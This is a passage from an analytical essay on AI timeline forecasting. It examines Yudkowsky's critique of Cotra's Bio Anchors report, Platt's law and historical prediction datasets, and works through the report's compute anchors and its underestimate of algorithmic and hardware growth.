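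But Yudkowsky was right about where the forecast was likely to go wrong. The worst estimate in Bio Anchors was its rate of algorithmic progress, which it put at about 30% a year, while a later estimate put it at 200%. He went too far in treating the growth of knowledge as something nobody could usefully measure. It could be measured by 2025, and putting the measured rates into a successor of Cotra's model moves the forecast date to about 2030.

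### The 20-watt brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts long before any computer could think, and nobody would have predicted AGI for that year. Yudkowsky asks why the brain's operations per second should be a better guide than its watts. If the answer is that brains and chips use energy differently, the same is true of computation. The difference is easier to see for energy because we know that neurons use it to pump ions and chips use it to switch transistors. We know far less about what a brain does with its computation, and in 2021 nobody knew what the first AGI would do with its own. Yudkowsky sums this up as "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He adds that since learning the details would show us the comparison is hopeless, we should stop relying on it now.

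Yudkowsky does name some differences between brains and chips. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a moment of perception can involve no more than about 100 steps in a row, while a chip can do a billion in a row each second. Fast serial machines can imitate slow parallel ones, but the reverse often fails, so some work that takes a brain a lot of computation should take a chip much less. He also cites energy, putting the brain at half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. One commenter disputed this, arguing that cells copy DNA at close to the physical minimum. Another objected that energy was irrelevant because the question was how many operations a mind needs. That objection seems right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's case because he had offered the energy figure as evidence that the brain's software is wasteful.

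Karnofsky's answer, which Alexander quotes in *Biological Anchors*, was to describe a world in which he would take a forecast based on power seriously:

- There is a sensible way to count only the power that does useful computing.
- AI performance improves systematically as that power increases.
- Machines are just coming within a few powers of ten of the brain's power use.
- AIs are just starting to succeed at tasks such as vision and speech recognition.
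- AIs seemed to reach insect-like abilities at about the time they used insect-like amounts of power.
- No clearly better measure is available.

He thinks compute fits this description and power doesn't. This answers the analogy well, because extra watts help an AI mainly by powering more computation, while extra training compute has improved AI over a very wide range.

The first two conditions show only that compute matters. There is less evidence that the brain's figure marks the right place on the scale. Machines began to see and recognise speech as they came close to the brain's estimated speed, which is some evidence for it. The comparison with small animals is much vaguer. Cotra judged that DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program used about as much compute as a honeybee and was about as impressive, but Alexander could not work out what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at.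 Yudkowsky argues in the 1988 scene that if matching biology's compute were nearly enough, the supercomputers of the day should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Moravec's missing lizard robots are a similar counterexample.

Alexander was more impressed by a table of Christiano's that compares natural and human-made devices. The natural ones usually come out ahead, often by a few powers of ten, and the estimates span about five powers of ten. He concluded that the brain's figure was usable with suitably wide error bars. The faster compute grows, the less those errors matter. When Moravec began forecasting, the price of computing fell tenfold every five years, so an error of five powers of ten shifted a forecast by 25 years. By the estimates Alexander uses, effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so the same error shifts a forecast by about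 five years. If that growth lasts, a comparison that was too crude to be of much use in 1988 could be good enough today.

The evolutionary anchor needs a separate defence because it compares two kinds of search. Adam Shimi, who wrote several comments interpreting Yudkowsky's essay, replied to Karnofsky that evolution and human research may follow unrelated paths. Evolution tries blind variations, while researchers have insights and build on them. We can learn about one path from the length of the other only if someone shows how they are connected. Karnofsky responded that this difference doesn't undermine the modest claim he needed, that researchers can use computation at least as well as evolution did.

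This claim is plausible, but it only supports an upper bound on the computation AGI will need, and gives no reason to expect AGI to need nearly as much as evolution used. Shimi accepted that the total computation used by evolution would be an upper bound, but doubted that anyone had measured it in the right units. Cotra counted the calculations in animals' nervous systems, but rerunning evolution would also require simulating their environment, at a level of detail that nobody knows.

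### More anchors, wider ranges

Bio Anchors uses six estimates of training compute, which run from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP in Alexander's summary. Yudkowsky gives no credit for this variety. "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you," he tells OpenPhil, though he concedes that if the estimates are spread widely enough, one may be right by coincidence. In his joke about mad science, carefully combining five methods of estimating the highest IQ on Earth with three of estimating the IQ needed to destroy it would still produce nonsense. He also thinks that readers trust a result more when it comes in a long report full of alternative calculations, even if the report lists ways it could be wrong.

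The statistical point is correct. Averaging helps when separate estimates scatter around the right answer. Averaging five estimates of a ship's length gives a better figure for its length, but doesn't give its weight. But this doesn't show that the brain's compute is irrelevant to AGI, so readers who weren't persuaded by the 20-watt analogy have no new reason to think that combining anchors is pointless.

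Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if we remove every anchor except the most plausible one, a brain-sized model trained on tasks lasting hours to days. The accuracy of the central date therefore depends mostly on whether that one estimate is sound.

The wide ranges also failed to cover the error that mattered, which was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra allowed an enormous spread in the compute required but used a fixed rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. As a result, the model was overconfident about timing, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

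Yudkowsky also thought that a model able to forecast human-level AI around 2050 should be able to make bold predictions about the next few years. His fictional OpenPhil replies that it doesn't have to, because its wide distribution doesn't claim to time AI precisely. Cotra could have given a better answer, because she did make a bold prediction in the real report. She expected spending on the largest training run to grow from a few million dollars to about $1 billion by 2025, and Alexander judges that her forecast of spending growth was close. But this success concerned the supply of compute, the one factor Yudkowsky had agreed could be graphed.

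### Does self-doubt push the date back?

Humbali mainly argues from modesty. Yudkowsky expects AGI earlier than Bio Anchors does, so he puts more probability on each of the coming years, and his distribution has lower entropy (it is less spread out). Humbali says that anyone who might be wrong should spread their probability more widely, which here means moving toward the report's median of about 2050.

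Yudkowsky replies that Humbali's rule leads to an absurd conclusion. The rule would count a forecast with a median 50,000 years away as humbler than the report's, because its probability is far more spread out. Yet that forecast implies about a 99% chance that AGI will not arrive within the next thousand years, and Humbali admits that anyone who announced that figure would sound overconfident. Spreading probability over more years reduces confidence about the exact date but can imply very high confidence about other questions, such as whether AGI will come this century.

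Yudkowsky left the rest as an exercise for readers. Several pointed out that a probability distribution already includes the chance of being wrong, so remembering that chance should not change it. One added that if you find a mistake in your reasoning, you should return to what you believed before, which need not be 2050. Another noted that you can raise the forecast's entropy and make its median earlier by taking probability from the report's peak around 2050 and spreading it over the next few years.

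Doubt about a model can raise or lower a forecast, depending on what the forecaster would believe without the model. Suppose her own model gives a 70% chance of AGI by 2040, and she trusts it 80%. If she would otherwise say 20%, her overall probability is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%, or 60%. If she would otherwise say 80%, it is 72%. To know which way to adjust, she needs an argument about what to believe without the model.

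Yudkowsky wins this argument, but Open Philanthropy didn't hold the position he refutes. He acknowledges this in the essay and attributes Humbali's reasoning to somebody he had met. His argument doesn't refute the related claim that if well-informed people have studied a question and reached a later date, their conclusion may itself be evidence. Yudkowsky dismisses that claim by saying he doesn't regard those people as his equals on the subject, but this is a judgement about them, and pointing to entropy can't settle it.

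Karnofsky relied on a milder version of Humbali's rule. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he says he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would put the probability at 60–65%, but here he lowered it to about 50% because he thought such important claims carry a burden of proof. That may be reasonable, but it assumes that the default is a world without transformative AI. Someone who already expected rapid progress would have no reason to make the same adjustment.

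### A limit or a best guess?

Karnofsky's broader defence is that Yudkowsky mistook the purpose of Bio Anchors. He accepts most criticisms of the report. He thinks transformative AI almost certainly won't come from a single gigantic run of trial and error, and expects it to grow out of narrower systems that become useful, attract money and data, and gradually take on broader work. He contrasts Bio Anchors with a climate model, which is meant to include every major influence on temperature. Bio Anchors leaves out influences already known to matter, such as the difficulty of finding suitable training data.

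What the report does provide, in his view, is a sense of which forecasts are hard to defend. By 2060, its trends make it affordable to train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks that need huge amounts of computation for each attempt. By 2100, they make it affordable to repeat all the computation done by animals in the course of evolution. Researchers would also have had 40 or 80 years to solve everything else. He turned this into probabilities for transformative AI, with a range outside which he would struggle to see somebody's reasoning:

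| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

This is a more careful claim than a predicted date, and much of the essay's criticism doesn't apply to it. If brute force would be enough by 2060, finding a method that needs less compute would only bring AI forward. But Yudkowsky was attacking a somewhat different claim. As Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors*, Cotra settled on using her result as a central estimate. The report's headline was a 50% chance by 2052, and saying that the report is really about limits doesn't answer a criticism of that median.

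The lower ends of Karnofsky's ranges, which rule out great confidence that AI is far away, look sound, but the upper end for 2036 looks much weaker. In 2021 he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, yet a median of about 2030 for AGI is now common. He may still be right, because transformative AI could come much later than AGI. But he based the upper limit less on compute trends than on his feeling that too many uncertain developments would have to happen within 15 years.

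### Uninformative and also too late?

The essay's fictional OpenPhil makes its best point near the end, when it asks whether its calculation at least gives a soft upper bound, an amount of compute that would probably be enough even if other methods need less. Yudkowsky says no, because nobody knows whether any amount of compute would make the method work. He suspected that a GPT-style network enlarged to human size would stop improving at a level not far beyond GPT-3.

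OpenPhil then argues that two of Yudkowsky's complaints conflict: that the calculation tells us nothing about when AGI will arrive, and that the report's date is predictably too late. If the method would work, better methods will probably arrive before it becomes affordable, so the report's date is likely to be too late, but the calculation still puts an upper limit on when AGI will arrive. If the method might never work, the calculation sets no limit, but AGI could easily arrive after the report's date, so nobody can say that the date is predictably too late.

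Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice" in this. He holds that we can learn very little from biological estimates about when AGI will arrive. Separately, his own view of AI leads him to think that the report's dates are too late. He put it more bluntly in a December 2025 discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*: "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He explained that he had said the dates were too late only because people who are told their estimate is invalid can fairly ask which way it is wrong.

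The revised position is consistent, because an estimate can be uninformative and still predictably late if there are independent grounds for calling it late. Suppose somebody picks a year between 2100 and 2200 out of a hat. The choice contains no information about AI, but a person who has other grounds for expecting AGI by 2050 can still say that it is too late.

Yudkowsky doesn't always keep to that condition. After his concession, he offers a fallback for readers who insist on biology. It places the compute needed for AGI on a scale between the 10^43 operations used by evolution and the much smaller number needed to run a single brain. As people learn more about building minds, the requirement falls from the evolution end toward the brain end. Gradient descent, the method used to train today's networks, has already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should lower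 it again. This is a reasonable argument for an earlier date, but it only works if the two ends of the scale are evidence about how much compute AGI needs. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't believe the argument, and calls it a way for people to make mostly the same errors and get a slightly better answer.

The same difficulty affects Yudkowsky's treatment of the evolutionary estimate. He says he could tell in 2006 that 10^43 FLOP was far too high, because somebody was bound to find a method that needed less compute than blind search. But an estimate known to be too high is still an upper limit. This one barely constrains the date, since it is 20 powers of ten above the roughly 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3. It is still some evidence, though, and Karnofsky's ranges need only weak evidence.

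Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave two conditions in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* for biology to set a true upper limit on the compute needed. Researchers must find the best available algorithm soon after there is enough compute to run it, and evolution must not have found anything that researchers can't. If both are true, machines will match the brain's performance by the time they match its compute. Kosoy doubted that this argument could justify the main anchors in Bio Anchors. Those anchors are estimates of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with current methods, which might stop improving before they match the brain.

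The dispute therefore depends on whether those methods keep improving with scale. They have done so for longer than Yudkowsky expected, which makes the soft upper bound more believable than it was in 2021, though still unproven.

Yudkowsky also had a separate reason for expecting AGI early. In his first review, Alexander pointed out that a new paradigm could as easily need more compute as less. Deep learning needed far more than Moravec had imagined, and older forecasters had mostly expected AI too soon. By 2026, Alexander thought Yudkowsky had been basically right. Either deep learning would succeed quickly, or the many people looking for something better would find it before the 2050s, and the first now seems to be happening. But this reasoning leaves out the possibility that deep learning stalls and nothing replaces it for decades. Someone making a similar argument in 1988 about the methods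 of that time and whatever came next would have had no warning of a wait of more than 30 years.

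## Does the habit of predicting AI in thirty years discredit the method?

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of the date in Bio Anchors because it fit Platt's law, a half-joking rule, named after the writer Charles Platt, that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 draft gave a median of about 2050. If forecasters give the same answer every decade, they are probably picking a number that sounds reasonable, whatever calculation they attach to it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky predicts that even two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI thirty years away.

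Readers disagreed about how much this mattered. Kokotajlo called it a crux. Bio Anchors has enough adjustable inputs to produce many different dates, and he thought that if people typically predicted AI in ten or sixty years, there would be less reason to suspect that bias had influenced which one it produced. Shimi answered that Yudkowsky's other arguments would stand even if nobody had predicted AI in thirty years. That is true of the 20-watt analogy and the argument about unknown algorithms, but Platt's law supports a separate charge, that forecasters adjust their inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the date sounds right.

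### Vinge's two forecasts

The law comes from a remark in a speech that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave at a NASA symposium. The abstract of Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge repeats the claim in the body of the speech and adds in brackets that Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. He cites a private communication, so Platt's own wording is unknown. Vinge's thirty years refers to how long people had been making such claims, while in Yudkowsky's stronger version every forecast puts AI thirty years away.

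Vinge wanted to avoid a date that keeps moving forward, so he also gave fixed years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Yudkowsky guesses that the "thirty years" in the abstract was a joke at Vinge's own expense, and thinks the range should count as the real forecast. The abstract's deadline passed in 2023 without a superhuman intelligence, although Vinge had predicted only the means to create one. The range ends in 2030, four years from now.

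Vinge based the forecast largely on the trend in computer hardware, citing Moravec's *Mind Children*. He expected the software to be hard, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. But he had little idea how far away such hardware was. At a 1992 workshop he described, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another suspected that they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The estimates varied so widely that a forecaster could have used them to defend almost any date.

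### What the collected predictions show

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this kind of folklore on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. A little over a third of the dates fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made: 21 of the 62 that Armstrong and Sotala labelled expert and 13 of the 33 they labelled non-expert. They also tested the theory that people expect AI near the end of their own lives, and found little sign of it. Only 12 of 55 predicted dates fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

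The predictions do cluster, but loosely. The cluster is centred on about twenty years, not thirty, and nearly two thirds of the predictions fall outside it. The paper also drew two harsher conclusions that have not held up: that experts predict no differently from anyone else, and that recent predictions resemble the ones that have already failed.

Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet when they compared experts with non-experts. The column they took to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. An expert who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. When Armstrong then sorted the predictors by field, 54% of AGI researchers put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of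 futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The habit therefore still appeared after the correction, but mostly among AGI researchers and futurists. Optimists may be more likely to join those groups.

The second conclusion suffers from a selection effect, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains with an invented example. In a simplified version, in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predict AI, one in ten years, one in twenty and one in thirty. By 2011, with no AI, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three ten-year predictions, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of the whole set, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. So if the failures look like the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found,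 recent predictions must differ from older ones.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, also compared older and newer predictions directly. It first cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, which left 65. For each, it recorded the earliest year by which the person's statement implied that AI was more likely than not. The results fit Platt's law better than the original study did:

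- The median gap between making a prediction and the predicted date is thirty years.
- The gap hardly changes with the year of the prediction (the correlation is 0.13).
- Predictions from before 2000 have a median date of 2024, and later ones have a median of 2042, according to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. The date moved back by 18 years.

These results are weaker than they look. Most of the predictions come from a period of about twenty years, which is too short to show much of a trend, and a few extreme values, such as one prediction for the year 3012, can distort a correlation. The six predictions from before 1980 all put AI less than thirty years away, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the gap between prediction and predicted date had always been the same. But an early survey of 63 researchers by Donald Michie found a median of fifty years, though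 it seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty. Surveys generally give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, probably because people with surprising views are more likely to publish them.

The data are also weak evidence about compute-anchored forecasts. In *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) looked for the reasoning behind the predictions, found only a little, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions. People also meant different things by human-level AI. If gut reactions cluster around thirty years, that is a good reason to distrust them, but it counts against a calculation only if the same gut feeling influenced the inputs.

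### Barnett's two regressions

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Matthew Barnett, who works on AI forecasting, drew a line representing Platt's law on the AI Impacts graph and thought the law held up well for something said half-jokingly. Karnofsky replied that a proper trend line wouldn't be close to the one Barnett had drawn. Barnett then fitted a trend line, and Alexander reproduced the results in *Biological Anchors*.

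With every prediction included, the trend line matched Platt's law poorly. It implied that a forecast made in 2020 should be more than thirty years out, so by that standard Cotra's date was slightly early. But ordinary regression minimises squared errors, so a few very distant predictions can shift the line a lot. Barnett tried again without the predictions beyond 2100, a cut-off he called arbitrary. This time the data fit the law tolerably well, and the median forecast was 25 years out.

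The second result is poor evidence for a fixed gap, because the cut-off affects older and newer predictions differently. A prediction from 1960 could look up to 140 years ahead and stay in the data, while one from 2010 could look at most 90 years ahead. The cut-off therefore lowers the later end of the trend line, the part that had departed from Platt's law. The median of 25 years doesn't prove much either, because, as Alexander points out, any set of forecasts will have some average gap, and Cotra's was 32 years. Alexander thought the more damaging version of the law, that the predicted date moves later by about a year every year, was roughly true when comparing 1960 with the present but not obviously true after 1980.

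### What a sound method would look like

A sound method and a psychological habit give different results when applied repeatedly. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every five years and will reach the level needed for human-level AI in 2035. A forecaster with the right inputs would find a gap of nine powers of ten in 1990, six in 2005 and three in 2020. At five years per power of ten, all three forecasts give 2035, whereas a forecaster who always says thirty years would predict 2020, then 2035, then 2050.

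| Year of forecast | Sound method | Thirty-year habit | Requirement keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2035 (45 years away) | 2020 | 2020 |
| 2005 | 2035 (30 years away) | 2035 | 2035 |
| 2020 | 2035 (15 years away) | 2050 | 2050 |

In 2005 the two forecasters agree, so a single forecast of thirty years cannot show which kind of forecaster made it. Telling them apart requires seeing how each one's predicted date changes over time.

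The last column shows how an honest calculation, by someone with no attachment to the number thirty, could produce the same dates as the habit. In 1990 this forecaster thinks the gap is only six powers of ten and predicts 2020. By 2005 compute has grown by three powers of ten, but the forecaster has also learned that the target needs a thousand times more compute than expected, so the gap is still six. The same thing happens by 2020. Moravec's successive estimates followed a milder version of this pattern. Cotra's change from running compute to training compute was a much larger revision in the same direction. Such revisions can be correct, but after several, a forecaster should expect another.

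Someone who knows almost nothing about when AI will arrive can also reasonably keep predicting it in thirty years. AI Impacts notes that some sensible probability distributions look the same however much time has passed. If AI has a 2.3% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is always about thirty years, so a person could give that forecast in 1990, 2005 and 2020 without making a mistake. Compute-anchored forecasters can't use this defense, because they claim to measure a gap that gets smaller every year.

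The best-known forecasters differ on this test. Kurzweil's 2029 date for the Turing test was exactly thirty years away when he first gave it, but he has kept it, as Legg has kept 2028. A sound method would produce a steady date, but so would stubbornness. Kurzweil kept his date even when his hardware forecast failed, which suggests that the date no longer depends much on the calculation.

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved closer over time, whereas Platt's law would have them stay about thirty years away. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, his median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The first two are rough conversions from the probabilities he gave for 2040, and the third was for a "point of no return" rather than AGI. Even so, his median went from about fifty years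 away to about five in less than five years.

Many other forecasters have also abandoned the thirty-year forecast. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, as Redwood Research noted. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts, found a significant cluster of people who expected very large effects by 2030, but warned that people who publish near-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive AI soon. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong that thirty years would keep sounding reasonable until the end. But a sound method wouldn't have moved its date from about 2050 to about 2030 within a few years unless at least one input had been badly wrong.

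### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky said that even if people had long been predicting AI in "a few decades," that could have been the right answer for much of the period. He expected transformative AI around 2060 and believed Yudkowsky expected it sooner. He read Moravec as forecasting in 1988 that AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. On either timeline, he thought this was impressive for a technology that nobody had a roadmap for and that would far exceed anything in existence. He was comparing the forecast with most people's intuition that AI was nowhere close and could be ignored, not with other futurists' views.

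If AGI arrives in 2030, roughly the median of many current forecasts, then anyone who said "thirty years" between 1990 and 2010 was within ten years of the truth, which is very good for a forecast of this kind. The same prediction was forty years too early if made in 1960 and twenty years too late if made in 2020. If AGI arrives in 2060 instead, Moravec's forecast, as Karnofsky read it, was forty or fifty years too early, and praising it requires a much more generous standard. Nobody has a good way to set that standard. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure how accurate forecasts of ten years or more usually are, and found many too vague to score.

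Karnofsky's reply addresses the claim that Bio Anchors must be wrong because it resembles a series of failed forecasts, since some of those forecasts may not have missed by much. But the reply doesn't address the charge that the date came from habit, because somebody who said "thirty years" in 1995 without calculating anything would deserve the same praise for accuracy as Moravec. Karnofsky conceded that none of this was an argument that Bio Anchors was correct.

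His better answer to the charge of habit was that his own median was forty years away, while several people he knew had medians of fifteen years or less based on their own readings of the same report. So the report doesn't lead everyone to an estimate near thirty years. But if careful readers can reach such different estimates from it, those estimates depend heavily on their own judgement, which a sense of what sounds reasonable could easily influence.

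Yudkowsky offers no direct evidence that Cotra adjusted her inputs to reach a familiar number. When his character makes the accusation in the essay, the character OpenPhil says his name in reproach, and Shimi took this as a sign that Yudkowsky meant the accusation as a quip. OpenPhil also claims that the same method would have pointed to about 2050 if used in earlier years. If that is true, Bio Anchors resembles the sound method in the table, at least in keeping its date fixed, and it is a coincidence that Cotra wrote it about thirty years before that date.

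## How did Bio Anchors reach 2050, and what did it get wrong?

Bio Anchors calculates its date from the four inputs of the crossing-point formula, with 2020 as the base year. Cotra spent the most time on the compute requirement and the least on algorithmic progress. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander blames algorithmic progress for most of the error in the date and thinks that correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. Working through the model suggests that the forecast needed more correction than this.

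### How much training a transformative model needs

As a formula, Cotra's estimate of training compute is:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

- F is the compute the model uses per second of its own experience.
- H is the "effective horizon length", the amount of experience the model needs to get one useful piece of feedback.
- K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback it must see. P is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers in the network. K and α are constants that describe how the need for data grows with the size of the network. Cotra used about 1,700 and 0.8, so a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much feedback.

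Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She guessed that this would take a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 billion parameters and running at 10^11 FLOP/s, and about an hour of play for each piece of feedback. For these inputs, the formula gives about 65 billion hours of play and 2×10^25 FLOP, which would have cost around $200 million in 2020. She was not surprised that nobody had paid that much for a skill with little commercial value.

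For a transformative model, Cotra set F at 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times her estimate for the brain, to allow for network designs less efficient than the brain's. She worked out P from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, which use between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input. A model working at human speed might process anything from one input every ten seconds to ten a second. (People speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second.) These ranges allow between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3×10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

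Cotra was least sure about H, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, but she expected a transformative model to need the human ability to pick up new skills quickly, which the usual training methods had not produced. GPT-3 had processed as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years and was still much less useful than a person at almost any job. Animals acquired their ability to learn through natural selection, which may take a whole generation to favor the better learner of two similar animals. An AI trained for the same ability might therefore need months or years of experience for each piece of feedback.

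There were also reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can reward a model immediately for actions that usually bring benefits later, much as parents praise a child for doing homework. A model can build a long argument from short steps of reasoning, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Cotra divided the range into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. Moving up from one horizon to the next multiplies the compute required by at least a thousand.

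### Six anchors and their weights

These three horizons gave Cotra three of her six anchors. She assigned each anchor a probability of being roughly right:

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation a brain does by age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network of about brain size, feedback every 32 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
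| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback every few years | 3×10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Network of about brain size, feedback every nine hours | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network of about brain size, feedback every year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

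The lifetime anchor starts from a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by a thousand, partly because AI models need far more experience than people do. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, had trained for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, so if a transformative model needed no more than that, somebody would probably have trained one already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP and gave less weight to those up to 10^27. This raised the lifetime median from 10^27 to 10^28 and counted against the anchor as a whole.

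She used a similar argument against the genome anchor. The human and mouse genomes each hold about 750 million bytes. If a network with that few parameters could learn as well as a mouse, training one to pick up new video games would have cost only about $2 million. Researchers had tried to train models that learn new skills this way, with little success.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons by 10^25 FLOP/s, the combined speed of all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment. She got the second figure by assuming a population of 10^21 animals, each with about the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm. She gave the last 10% of her probability to requirements larger than any of the anchors, and assumed that if one of those is correct, nobody builds transformative AI this century.

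### When the compute becomes affordable

The other three inputs determine how quickly AI projects reach these amounts. One is algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She capped the total reduction by 2100 at a hundredfold for the lifetime and short-horizon requirements, a thousandfold for the medium-horizon one, and a hundred-thousandfold for the evolution one. She reasoned that lower requirements left less room for reduction.

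Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* collects Cotra's other two forecasts and her reasons for them. Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She thought chips designed for AI could bring some quick savings, and after that she counted on new technologies such as optical computing. She considered these price estimates the ones "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had not interviewed any hardware experts or read the industry's own forecasts.

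Cotra expected spending on a single training run to reach $1 billion by 2025. She estimated what a leading company might pay for a transformative model in 2040. The largest technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and were worth close to $1 trillion, and she thought they could borrow up to half of that, so a project costing hundreds of billions was possible. The final training run would use between a tenth and a half of the budget, or about $100 billion. To grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years, spending would have to double a little faster than every two and a half years. Cotra capped spending at 1% of the largest economy's output, by comparison with the Manhattan and Apollo projects.

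With these inputs, the model gives an 8% chance that somebody can afford the necessary compute by 2030, rising to about 17% by 2036, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The chance passes 50% in 2052. Cotra's own median for transformative AI was 2050.

### The growth rate, forecast and measured

In 2025, John Crox compared Epoch AI's data with the growth rates in Tom Davidson's 2023 model. Davidson had added the effect of AI on AI research, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes his model as using the same basic method as Bio Anchors, so most of Crox's findings apply to both. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic progress multiplied that by 3.0, whereas Cotra and Davidson had assumed a factor of only about 1.3 for algorithmic progress.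 They had also not accounted for companies making their training runs longer.

In a simple calculation, raising the growth rate of training compute from 3.6-fold to 10.7-fold a year moves the forecast date from 2042 to 2032. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train and the medium-horizon anchor requires 3×10^34, so the gap in 2020 was roughly 12 powers of ten. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes 0.56 of a power of ten annually, which would take about 22 years to close the gap. Growth of 10.7-fold closes 1.03 a year, which would take about 12 years.

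This simplifies the model a good deal, and even the slower rate gives a date ten years earlier than Cotra's, because she didn't assume steady growth. For training costs to rise from a few million dollars in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, spending had to roughly triple every year. With her other inputs, that makes effective compute grow about fivefold a year. After 2025, the inputs that Hadshar lists give growth of only 2.1- to 2.6-fold a year. Crox's figure for Davidson's model was about 2.5-fold, against a measured rate of about 12-fold. Alexander's 3.6 therefore matches neither period of Cotra's forecast. He gives the same figure for the measured growth of physical compute, so it may be a slip.

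Cotra underestimated growth in physical compute as well as algorithmic progress. She expected the rapid rise in spending to end in 2025, after which physical compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, half the measured rate. If compute keeps growing at its recent pace, that assumption will account for almost as much of the error as her estimate of algorithmic progress. If growth slows in the next few years, though, she will only have expected the slowdown too soon.

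The price forecast was also too cautious at first. In 2022, Cotra raised her estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy. She had based it on an outdated chip two or three times slower than its replacement, had used rental prices two or three times higher than big companies pay, and had assumed that training used a third of a chip's capacity when about half was possible. Correcting all three raises the estimate by a factor of six to fourteen. Even so, a dollar bought more computation by 2023 than she had forecast for 2025 after the revision, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Hadshar cites. Alexander, who had more years of data, judged her forecast of how fast prices would fall "pretty close".

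### Forty-four-fold in seven years

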